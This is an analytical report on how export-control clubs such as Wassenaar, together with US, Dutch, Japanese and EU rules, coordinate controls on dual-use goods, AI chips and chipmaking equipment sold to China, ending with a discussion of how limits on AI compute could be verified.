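Most of the officials and researchers Pryor interviewed named China as a main point of disagreement. Segal, an American analyst, wrote in 2004 that European and Japanese governments were approving sales to China of chipmaking equipment at least two generations beyond Wassenaar's threshold. But several people in Japan told Pryor that their country read the rules more strictly than Europe did, and in some cases more strictly than the United States did.

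These impressions are hard to test because governments publish so little. At the time, Britain reported the number and value of licences for each destination, and the United States reported them only for restricted destinations. Japan, France and Germany published nothing on dual-use licences. Licence figures can also be misleading. Exporters often don't need a licence to ship to an ally, so an ally that buys a lot of sensitive equipment may hardly appear in the figures.

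Pryor used customs records instead, but a customs code describes what a product is, while a control-list number also depends on how well it performs. One control number for encryption equipment matches 74 of the most detailed customs codes, and most of those codes also cover goods that need no licence. Using American data, Pryor picked eight codes whose goods were likely to be controlled, in five groups: encryption equipment, navigation instruments, thermal imaging, chemical-weapon ingredients and telescopic rifle sights.

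The three countries' combined exports to China in these groups rose from $219 million in 1998 to $1.76 billion in 2015, about five and a half times as much after inflation. There was no general decline after September 2010, when a collision between a Chinese trawler and Japanese coastguard ships set off a long territorial quarrel. Trends differed between countries selling the same technology, and between technologies sold by the same country.

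Pryor then tested several explanations:

- The United States and Japan, which see China as a military threat, sold less of the equipment with the most direct military uses. Britain sold relatively more of it.
- Britain sold less of the technology that could help a government abuse human rights. The United States sold plenty, despite its stated concern about the subject.
- A country's dependence on exports, and the size of the industry concerned, did not predict how much it sold. Pryor had expected commercial interests to matter more.
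- Giving the defence ministry a larger role in licensing did not clearly reduce sales. But with three countries and one fixed score for each, the test could not separate the ministry's influence from everything else about the country.

Pryor concluded that similar members apply export controls differently, which casts doubt on the clubs' effectiveness. The conclusion may be right, but these data support it only weakly. About 17 per cent of the observations are missing. Britain reports no cyanide exports to China and treats rifle sights as arms, so its result for the goods that are most military comes from thermal equipment alone. Chemicals fall under the Australia Group, and the American controls on navigation items are mostly unilateral, so only part of the sample tests Wassenaar.

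The thermal code is the weakest. China's share of British exports under it rose from about 0.7 per cent to about 8 per cent, but fewer than 5 per cent of the goods it covers are likely to need a licence. Nearly all the growth could have been ordinary laboratory instruments. If officials had refused every controlled sale, the total would have dropped by about a twentieth, which would be easy to miss in figures that vary widely from year to year.

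Better codes would not solve the whole problem, because export totals also depend on how much buyers order. Suppose Chinese buyers order $100 million of controlled cameras from country A and $60 million from country B. If A refuses a fifth of its orders and B refuses none, A still exports $80 million to B's $60 million and looks laxer. Comparing licensing decisions requires data on applications as well as sales, preferably for similar applications to both licensing offices.

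Official totals have the same limitation. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026) lists China as the largest destination for the EU's dual-use exports, with 25 per cent by value, and counts 487 refused transactions. Neither figure shows how often governments turned down a Chinese buyer.

### Different rules around the same list

Published rules are better evidence of uneven practice than trade figures. One example from Pryor's study is thermal cameras, which both firefighters and soldiers use. The American control list has one entry for cameras that take more than nine frames a second and a looser one for slower cameras, which the United States controls on its own. In 2009 Washington began requiring a licence to send the slower cameras to certain military users in China.

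American manufacturers complained that firms in Europe, Japan and China were selling similar cameras more easily. In May 2009 the US government dropped the licence requirement for certain cameras going to 37 countries, and sales jumped over the following year. By contrast, in 2016 the EU still required a licence for components of mass-market encryption products, which the United States no longer did.

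Members have also been slow to tell each other which exports they have refused. US congressional auditors found in 2002 that 65 per cent of the Missile Technology Control Regime's members did not report refusals on time. That regime's no-undercut rule cannot work when a refusal has not been reported, and Wassenaar depends even more on prompt reports.

A 2009 National Research Council report, which Pryor quotes, described mutual suspicion behind these differences. The United States thought other members did not take security threats seriously enough, while several of them thought Washington was using export controls to protect its own high-tech firms. Members can't settle that dispute by agreeing on a technical list.

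### The intrusion software dispute

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members, then 41, unanimously added surveillance systems to the control list. Britain and France had proposed controls because governments in Egypt, Syria, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates had used Western surveillance technology against their own citizens around the time of the Arab Spring. Some of the new entries concerned equipment for monitoring internet traffic, and others concerned intrusion software, which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or change how the machine behaves.

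The EU and Japan adopted the controls in 2014. The United States is usually one of the first to adopt Wassenaar's changes, but in this case the Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposal for public comment in 2015. Google, Microsoft, Symantec, members of Congress and civil-society groups objected strongly.

Critics worried that a broad rule would hinder security research. Researchers who look for software flaws often write code that breaks into a computer, to prove that an attacker could do the same, and share it with colleagues and companies abroad. Under such a rule, a researcher in California might have needed a government licence to show a German company a flaw in its own product.

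In March 2016 the U.S. Commerce and State departments said they would ask the other Wassenaar members to remove the controls on intrusion software. The members kept the controls, but in December 2017 they agreed to exempt people who report security flaws or respond to cyberattacks. The United States adopted the amended controls in 2021, eight years after agreeing to the original ones in Vienna.

Charles Lipson warned that governments which avoid a ratification debate don't find out how much support an agreement has at home. This happened to American officials, who met most of the opposition after they had joined the consensus. Ratification might have exposed the problem earlier, but it might also have stopped the controls altogether. The informal procedure let the EU and Japan go ahead while the Americans argued, and then let members fix the text.

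This was a disagreement among allies, and they eventually settled it. They have found no way to settle the one with Russia.

### Russia's veto

The pandemic had kept Wassenaar's members from holding a plenary since 2019. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), they met again on 30 November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By then many members were trying to cut Russia off from the kinds of goods on the club's list, but Russia still had a vote on what the list included.

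According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, Russia values the status of membership, wants to make sure the club is not directed against it, and can veto proposals that might harm its economic or security interests. Since 2022 the club has failed to adopt several major proposals. Members had discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and SIPRI notes that governments have since adopted these controls outside the club.

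Russia has not blocked every change to Wassenaar's control lists. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports that the club updated its lists that year, and it did so again in 2025. But the European Commission complained that the clubs made few changes in 2024, and blamed Russia's behaviour. Wassenaar was not fast before the war either. CSIS estimates that adding a new technology can take up to three years.

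Russia has shown no wish to leave, and the other members can't expel it because the club has no expulsion procedure and Russia could veto a new one. If the others carried on as though Russia had left, some of them might object. CSIS warns that "Wassenaar minus one" could become "minus several", and the club's broad membership, which includes India and Turkey, is one of its advantages. Expulsions from international bodies are rare. In one of the few comparable cases, the South American trade bloc Mercosur suspended Venezuela in 2016.

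American and European officials discussed "Wassenaar minus one" at a joint trade and technology meeting in January 2024. They considered excluding Russia or continuing the club's work without it, but settled on neither. Replacing the club would also be difficult, because many countries' laws rely on the Wassenaar lists and European governments feared a new body would look like a coalition against China and damage their trade. SIPRI observes that proposals for alternatives have gained little support.

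Industry was divided too. The VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 mechanical engineering companies, wanted members to implement the controls they had discussed regardless of what Russia did. Two Swedish trade associations wanted a separate EU regime. Finland's largest employers' association complained that the deadlock was leading to inconsistent national decisions.

### Agreeing without Russia

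Some willing governments ended up adopting matching controls outside the club's consensus procedure, known as plurilateral controls. Experts still discuss proposals in the club and work on their technical wording. If Russia blocks a proposal, its supporters can write similar controls into their national lists. This table gives the main dates for 2024 from a CSIS compilation.

| Date | Government | New controls |
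|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July | Italy | Quantum technologies, semiconductors |
| 6 September | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, an advanced transistor design, additive manufacturing |
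| 7 September | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Semiconductors, quantum computing, scanning electron microscopes |
| 3 October | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |

Britain said it was addressing weaknesses in the multilateral system, and Japan said it was supplementing Wassenaar. Norway explained that countries were moving together because buyers could otherwise get around the controls by ordering from a country without them.

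The American rule of 6 September also rewarded governments that matched it. American exporters can send a newly controlled item without a licence to a country that has an equivalent control on it, so each matching control a government adopts gives it easier access to one more kind of American equipment. The exception covered 24 technologies and initially eleven countries (Japan, Australia and nine in Europe), though not every country qualified for every technology. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group get a similar benefit when they trade with the United States in tritium targets.

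This has an advantage over a new club because nobody has to negotiate a charter or agree on who belongs. It also gives Washington more power than Wassenaar does, since American officials decide whose controls are equivalent. CSIS notes that the system works only if those officials know which companies make the technology, and where. If a country with an important producer doesn't match the controls, the United States may go back to rules that cover foreign-made goods, which its allies have resented since CoCom.

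Goods move freely within the EU, so a quantum computer that needed a licence to leave France could be shipped to a member state with no such control and exported from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the Commission's vice-president, gave this as a reason for a single EU list. Seven member states (France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden) had adopted national controls on emerging technologies, which could differ in wording, legal form and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

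EU law lets the Commission amend the common control list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the clubs or under treaties, and the Wassenaar Arrangement had not adopted the missing items. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that all of them had accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated that as sufficient to add the items.

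The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) acknowledges that some of these commitments cover items not yet on the club's own list. Its legal reasoning treats a promise made by some members as a club commitment, even though another member vetoed the decision. This approach still required all 27 EU governments to agree, so the EU avoided Russia's veto but kept a version of the consensus rule.

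The new list took effect in November 2025, after a two-month period in which the European Parliament and EU governments could object. Britain announced days later that it would adopt the EU's additions, as Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls* reports. The EU's 2026 update, which took effect on 20 November 2026, again included commitments that member states had accepted within Wassenaar, among them controls on chipmaking equipment, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

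The European Commission now treats this as normal work. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (July 2026) describes the Commission's task as keeping the EU list in line with the clubs' decisions and with the additional Wassenaar commitments. In it, the Commission asks to keep its power to amend the list for another five years.

### A smaller coalition inside the club

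SIPRI's researchers take roughly the view that Wassenaar still does its most useful job. In June 2026 they called the Russian veto arguably the most significant challenge to the clubs, but thought the clubs' survival and the failure of proposed replacements showed how much governments still needed them. On this view, the plenary's vote matters less than it seems because members still work together on the hard part of controlling quantum computers, which is describing the dangerous ones in terms that both a customs officer and a manufacturer can apply.

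At least 32 of Wassenaar's 42 members have acted without waiting for Russia. The 26 that belong to the EU now apply its expanded control list. Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Norway have all tightened their own controls. If these countries include every important producer of an item, the lack of consensus matters little. Russia is not a major supplier of the most advanced chipmaking equipment, so its refusal to control those machines would not by itself give a buyer another source.

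The opposite view is that Wassenaar no longer decides the most important controls. Its members can still agree on incremental changes, such as those of 2025, but they could not agree on the controls that some governments cared about enough to adopt on their own. Without those controls, the list is also less useful to countries that copy it. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel follow Wassenaar's controls without being members, and they now have to choose between its list and a longer one drawn up by some of its members.

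The coalition controls the blocked items, but without all the obligations that come with a Wassenaar listing. Members must report a sale that another member has refused only if the item is on Wassenaar's own list. If Canada refuses to sell a quantum computer and another member sells an identical one, Wassenaar's rules do not require the seller to tell anyone. EU law makes member states consult each other before approving a sale that another has refused, and allies can share information privately. India and Turkey may adopt similar controls, but they have made no commitment in Wassenaar on the blocked items.

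The two views are probably both right, for different goods. Where only a few allied countries can make something, agreement among them is enough, and the club is useful as a place for their experts to meet. The case for a wider agreement is stronger for additive manufacturing, because companies in many countries, including China, make industrial 3D printers. A buyer refused by a coalition of 32 can order from someone else. Russia's veto does more damage for these goods, although China, which is outside Wassenaar, would be a gap even without it.

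American behaviour is a greater threat to the club's technical work than Russia's veto. SIPRI cites reports that in March 2025 the US Department of Commerce restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments". SIPRI now describes the United States as a leading member "until recently". Russia can block decisions, but other governments' experts can still work on the wording of proposals. They will do it less well without the Americans, since American companies make many of the products concerned.

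The Biden administration went beyond the Wassenaar lists in its chip rules aimed at China but continued to support the arrangement's work. The Trump administration has also used export controls as leverage in trade talks with Beijing. An ally that matches an American control gives up sales on the assumption that American firms will too, so it has less reason to adopt the control if Washington might relax it in return for a trade concession.

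SIPRI worries that national and EU controls adopted outside the clubs will erode the habits that made those controls possible, such as joint assessment of new technology and information exchange. For now, the coalition still draws on those habits, because the blocked proposals began as club proposals. It could later write its controls elsewhere, and the club would then lose the work that now justifies keeping it.

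SIPRI also suggests that members review China's stalled applications to Wassenaar and two other clubs, since membership might in the long run bring Chinese controls closer to the agreed lists, though it calls this highly challenging. Under the consensus rule, China would also gain a veto, and members don't want China to buy several of the technologies they most want to control.

The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026, with South Korea in the chair.

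## How controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment are coordinated now

The controls on which AI chips and chipmaking machines China may buy consist of American regulations, Dutch and Japanese national rules, and an unpublished understanding among the three governments. No export-control club sets them, because Russia's veto has kept the newest semiconductor items off Wassenaar's list.

Controlling AI chips takes less international cooperation than controlling the machines that make them. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, so the United States can restrict them more or less alone, even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The machines come from several countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon, and it dominates the market for older immersion machines, which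 use deep ultraviolet light. Tokyo Electron in Japan competes with the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research in equipment that deposits and etches the layers of a chip, so a Chinese factory that loses its American suppliers can often buy from Japan instead.

### From one country to three

The United States acted alone when it imposed new chip controls on China on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send high-end AI chips to anyone in China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally presumed it would refuse. They also needed one for otherwise uncontrolled items going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, including logic chips of 16 nanometres or less. American citizens and companies could not help those factories without a licence, even if all the equipment was foreign. BIS's power over services had traditionally covered only weapons of mass destruction,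 so it had to argue that supporting advanced chip production could amount to supporting such weapons. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* describes the October rules as a reversal of nearly thirty years of trade policy.

Nvidia responded by selling China slightly slower chips. BIS later judged them nearly as good for training AI models and restricted them in October 2023. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had legally obtained H800s, one of the slower chips, and it used them to train R1, the model that startled American investors in January 2025.

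After the United States issued its October 2022 rules, an American official told Reuters that the rules would lose their effect over time unless other countries joined. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with Washington, and both governments announced their plans that March. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July under a 1949 foreign trade law. The Dutch rules took effect in September under an article of the EU's dual-use regulation that lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security.

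Chinese buyers stocked up while some of the controls were not yet in force. According to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. BIS made its 2016 tritium rule effective the day it was published to prevent such a rush, but three governments with separate legal procedures can't easily do the same.

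The secrecy of the understanding also prevents anyone outside the three governments from knowing whether a Dutch or Japanese sale violates it. Many in Congress think the allies have been slow to do their part. Congress reached a similar view of the Western Europeans in 1951, when their cooperation with the embargo on the Soviet bloc was secret.

### How American law reaches a machine made abroad

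The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over certain goods that have never been in the country. The rule applies if an item was made directly with American technology or software, or with equipment that is itself a product of American technology.

Suppose a Japanese company designs and builds an etching machine in Japan, and the machine contains a small controller chip that a factory in Taiwan made with an American machine. Under the version of the rule that BIS issued in December 2024, the chip counts as American, and a chipmaking machine containing even one such chip can fall under American controls. If the etching machine is going to a Chinese factory that BIS has restricted, the Japanese company needs a US licence. CSIS points out that practically every chip in the world meets this test, because chip factories everywhere use some American equipment.

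American customs officers can't stop a shipment in Yokohama, so the rule depends on the United States' ability to punish the company afterwards. It can impose fines, seize assets and cut the company off from American technology. Losing that technology would badly hurt ASML, whose immersion machines use light sources that its subsidiary Cymer makes in California. The threat works like the penalty on the seller in the two-supplier example.

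The rule also gives governments a reason to write their own controls. The December 2024 version exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which already had their own. It covered sales from South Korea of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, but South Korea could be exempted if it adopted equivalent controls.

### What the allies' laws lack

Dutch and Japanese officials can put a machine on a control list, but they have few of the other powers that BIS uses.

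| Kind of control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed items | Can single out one country | Generally not aimed at one country |
| Named buyers | Entity List, including many Chinese chip firms | EU must use sanctions law; Japan's list covers weapons programmes and some military uses |
| Unlisted goods for a particular use | Weapons; since 2022 also advanced chip production in China | Mostly weapons and military uses |
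| Services by citizens | Includes help to advanced chip factories in China | Weapons of mass destruction only |
| Goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent |

A control list without these other powers is easy to evade. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for certain chemicals that South Korean chipmakers used. Japanese firms responded by moving production to subsidiaries in South Korea, which Japanese law did not prevent. Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export administration, warned the Senate in February 2023 that the deal with the Netherlands and Japan would leave a similar gap, with Dutch and Japanese companies still able to supply goods and services to China that their American competitors could not.

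Legal powers are only part of the explanation. The Dutch and Japanese governments already had the laws they needed in October 2022, but their controls took effect eleven and nine months later, respectively. South Korea and Taiwan use laws unrelated to export control to restrict what their citizens and firms may do for Chinese chipmakers. CSIS concludes that willingness and enforcement capacity also matter, and willingness depends partly on what a government thinks it will lose. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned publicly that China would not "just swallow" Dutch controls.

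### Machines already in Chinese factories

The most important gap concerns equipment that China has already bought. The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) from the Vandenberg Coalition, an American advocacy group that supports tighter controls, reports that China has imported hundreds of immersion lithography machines from the Netherlands. These machines need constant attention, and ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at chip factories to calibrate tools, replace parts and do preventive maintenance, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

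American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are, even if the tools are of a kind their governments might no longer let them sell. This is the case in the two-supplier table where one country refuses and the other sells. The American firms lose the service business, which can bring a toolmaker as much as a quarter of its income, and the Chinese factories keep running.

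Some experts told ChinaTalk that if servicing stopped, all these tools would be unusable within a year. ChinaTalk is more doubtful. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit most of their field engineers in China, and those engineers would still be there after the companies left, probably on better pay. Parts would be harder for China to replace. The lasers that light an immersion machine wear out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, though a Beijing company, RSLaser, might provide a substitute. Chinese firms are close to the frontier in etching and deposition, but not in lithography. So a servicing ban would probably do serious damage only if it also covered spare parts, and its main effect would be on lithography.

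The research firm TrendForce notes that Chinese companies can also place equipment in factories for older chips, which the controls do not directly cover. A machine imported to make car chips can later be used for other things.

### Chip rules that kept changing

American policy on the chips themselves has reversed several times in less than two years.

| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
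| January 2025 | Issued the diffusion rule, which sorted every country into three tiers |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China |
| May 2025 | Announced it was rescinding the diffusion rule |
| July–August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government |
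| January 2026 | Replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review |
| March 2026 | Withdrew a draft of a new rule on AI chip exports |

The diffusion rule was the Biden administration's attempt to control AI chips worldwide. Eighteen allies and partners could buy the chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them at all. Most of the world fell in between, with limits on how many chips each country could import. Membership in the export-control clubs had little bearing on a country's tier. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland, which belongs to all four clubs, was in the middle tier, as was India, which belongs to three. The Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule two days before companies had to comply.

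The United States loosened its chip controls without any other government's agreement, whereas removing an item from a club's list requires the agreement of every member. Acting alone is an advantage if the old rule was a mistake, as many chip buyers thought the diffusion rule was. But it makes the United States a difficult partner for governments that give up sales at its request. A Dutch official could reasonably ask why ASML should stop repairing machines in China while the United States lets Nvidia sell finished chips there and takes a share of the revenue.

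The H200 decision has had less practical effect than seemed likely. Faisal (2026), drawing partly on Bloomberg, reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors not to count on revenue from China. It still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter. ChinaTalk notes that BIS made a major update to its rules on chipmaking equipment every year from 2022 to 2024 but has made no substantive one since December 2024.

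### What Pax Silica adds

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on the supply chains behind AI, which run from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. They agreed to cooperate to secure supplies, look for joint investments and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern.

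Pax Silica is a political commitment, like the clubs' guidelines, but it has no control list, no system for telling partners about refused sales, and no rule against making a sale that a partner has refused. It also sets no deadline for adopting any particular control, so a government could sign it and go on licensing exactly as before. The Netherlands, whose chipmaking machines matter most, took part in the founding meeting but did not sign there.

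If it helps export controls at all, it probably does so through incentives. A country that expects investment and reliable access to American chips has something to lose by helping China get around the rules. So far this is a hope about how members will behave, and the text gives them no specific duties.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which takes a harder line than Pax Silica. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), the act's Republican sponsor in the Senate, says it addresses two gaps: Chinese firms use subsidiaries and front companies, and allies sell and service products that American firms may not.

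The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version that went before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sets out the procedure in detail:

1. Within 90 days, American officials identify "chokepoint" equipment, which China cannot make in volume to the standard of the market leader, and the Chinese factories that matter most.
2. The administration asks allied suppliers to control that equipment throughout China, and to require licences for exports to the listed factories and for servicing there.
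3. If an ally has not done so by the deadline, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to its equipment. It can claim jurisdiction over the machines or restrict how companies use the American components inside them.
4. If the ally later matches the controls, the United States can lift its own. If the ally then weakens them, Washington must reimpose its controls within 60 days of deciding that this has happened.

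The last step covers an ally's "licensing administration policies or practices" as well as its published rules. That is a large change from the clubs, which cannot penalise generous licensing. Beck and Gahlaut wanted members to vote on such cases, and Joyner wanted a panel of independent experts. Under the MATCH Act, the American government would judge them, and American companies compete with the firms concerned.

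The original bills set a deadline of 150 days. The House text allowed 240, plus one extension of up to 60, which would give Chinese buyers up to 300 days to stock up. NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* cites congressional figures that China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking tools in 2024. At that rate it would buy about $16 billion worth in 150 days and $31 billion in 300, though the act would cover only part of it. The version now going into the annual defence bill reportedly returns to 150 days.

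Lawmakers have narrowed the act in other ways. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported in April that they had removed a ban on selling China cryogenic etching tools, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make. Tom's Hardware reported that the ban on immersion lithography machines remained, along with restrictions on five named Chinese chip firms. The original Senate text would have made it policy to deny licences for servicing. In the negotiated version, according to Faisal, a company such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban. The House text also exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as South Korean memory-chip plants, and would expire after five years.

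The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026. The committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records that on the same day members voted 44 to 0 to give the government ten years to bring cases over export violations. The ten-year limit would help when violations are discovered late, a problem that weakened the punishment of Toshiba Machine. In July, Senate leaders put the MATCH Act into a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's report that the Senate Banking Committee chairman endorsed it on 3 December. According to Faisal, this was the last approval the sponsors needed from the congressional leadership. Congress hopes to vote on the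 defence bill before its year-end recess, and the act is not yet law.

### The allies' answer

The Dutch government has campaigned against the act since June. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). He added that if Congress passes the act, the Dutch will ask the administration not to enforce it (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). He also said that European controls were effective and that there was no leakage, which is hard to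 reconcile with the servicing that European firms openly do.

Money is a large part of the dispute. ASML makes about a fifth of its sales in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk. JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act would reduce ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce, quoted in The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment*, warned that the American bills would "severely disrupt" global supply chains.

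Europe's leaders could tell their companies to ignore American orders, as they did over the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. ChinaTalk doubts they would do the same over the MATCH Act. Talks with the Dutch and Japanese have gone on for years, so the demand would not surprise them. Both governments already tolerate American jurisdiction when it stops smugglers moving banned tools through third countries. The Netherlands also criticised American restrictions in 2023, but it introduced its own controls that year and has tightened them several times since.

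The pattern may not hold, though. *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article citing Reuters, reports that the Dutch prime minister called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami. The White House has told Europeans that the bill is Congress's own initiative. If the president is lukewarm about enforcing a law that allies are openly asking him to ignore, ASML may judge the penalty unlikely.

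### How chips still reach China

Smugglers move AI chips through front companies and resellers in other countries. In the best-known estimate, published in 2025, the think tank CNAS calculated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The range is so wide that smuggling could be a minor problem or could largely defeat the controls.

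Court cases give firmer but much smaller numbers. In December 2025, on the day President Trump announced the H200 decision, the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At around $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 4 per cent of CNAS's middle estimate for one year. Court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors detect, so the gap does not show that CNAS is wrong. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China.

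Companies in China also have legal ways to get computing power. They stockpiled chips before each round of controls, and DeepSeek reportedly trained an earlier model on A100s that it had bought before October 2022. They can rent time on advanced chips in data centres abroad, which involves no shipment to China that customs officers could stop.

Two other bills in the defence package address these routes. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips after export, by location or by inventory checks. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months, and also targets remote access. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that the House committee approved an earlier version, with a two-year ban, by 42 votes to 2. Nvidia has announced that it will require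 some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can locate processors for government audits. None of these measures would create a shared record of suspicious buyers. If Singapore turned away a front company, no public arrangement would oblige it to warn Malaysia, whereas a club's denial notification would reach every member.

### Adoption and refusal

Allies have been fairly good at adopting the lists of controlled items. The Netherlands and Japan had new rules in force within a year of the American ones, while Wassenaar can take up to three years to add an item. Several other governments have since matched some of the controls without going through Wassenaar's consensus procedure. But no ally has adopted American-style restrictions on servicing. Allies have also been slow to name Chinese chip firms as restricted buyers, though Taiwan added the technology company Huawei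 and the chipmaker SMIC to its public list in June 2025. Governments have moved faster on controls they could adopt under existing law than on those that would have required a new kind of power.

The clearest refusal concerns machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had given ASML a licence in 2018 to sell one to a Chinese customer, but did not renew it after American pressure. ASML never shipped the machine, and China cannot buy one elsewhere. Because the Dutch had at first approved the sale, the reversal is better evidence of coordination than most of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's refusals, which members might have made anyway.

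Below that level, suppliers have sold a great deal. China accounted for 39 per cent of the main toolmakers' revenue in 2024, according to congressional figures cited by NTD. Some of that equipment was for ordinary chips that nobody was trying to control, and the total does not show how many orders licensing offices rejected. Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan's controls did not start from a presumption of denial. The American government did presume denial for advanced AI chips until January 2026, when it began reviewing some of them case by case.

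## Whether chip controls need a treaty and inspectors

Governments may want chip controls for either of two purposes. One is to keep chips from particular buyers, such as the Chinese military or a terrorist group, which is what the export-control clubs have always done. The other is to get every country, including those that make the chips, to accept limits on how large an AI model anyone may train or how much computing power anyone may use. No club has tried to do this. The missile regime, for example, restricts what its members sell but not the missiles they build for themselves.

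### Refusing a sale and limiting everyone

A supplier can refuse a sale without the buyer's consent, so the Dutch, Japanese and American governments don't need a treaty with China to refuse to license a machine for sale there. They do need the same control list, quick notice of each other's refusals and some reason not to cheat. Their licensing offices already hold much of the information, so cooperation is largely a matter of sharing it.

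A limit on training needs much more than an export control does. If the United States and China agreed to cap the computing used to train any one model, both could break the agreement with chips they already have. They would not need export licences, so there would be no refusals for governments to report. Without inspections, each would have to take the other's word for what was happening in its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, predicts that a treaty without verification would be "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on with its own.

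For chip controls, inspection matters more than legal form. The SALT II missile limits held for years without ratification, but each side could observe the other's missiles by satellite. Satellites can't show what a chip is computing, so inspectors would have to enter data centres, many of which belong to private companies. Foreign inspectors would need a legal right to enter, a budget and a procedure for when a company refuses. It is hard to imagine governments arranging all that without a treaty.

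Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could do part of what a treaty would do. They expect rival states to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. They call this shared vulnerability Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it would restrain everyone without long negotiations. But they also recommend inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs ordinary services. And a government can't threaten a project it doesn't know about, so a hidden data centre would defeat this arrangement just as it would defeat a treaty.

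Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and sort the work of verification into three jobs:

- watching the chips in declared data centres, so that nobody uses them for a banned purpose
- tracking every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre
- finding existing chips that nobody declared.

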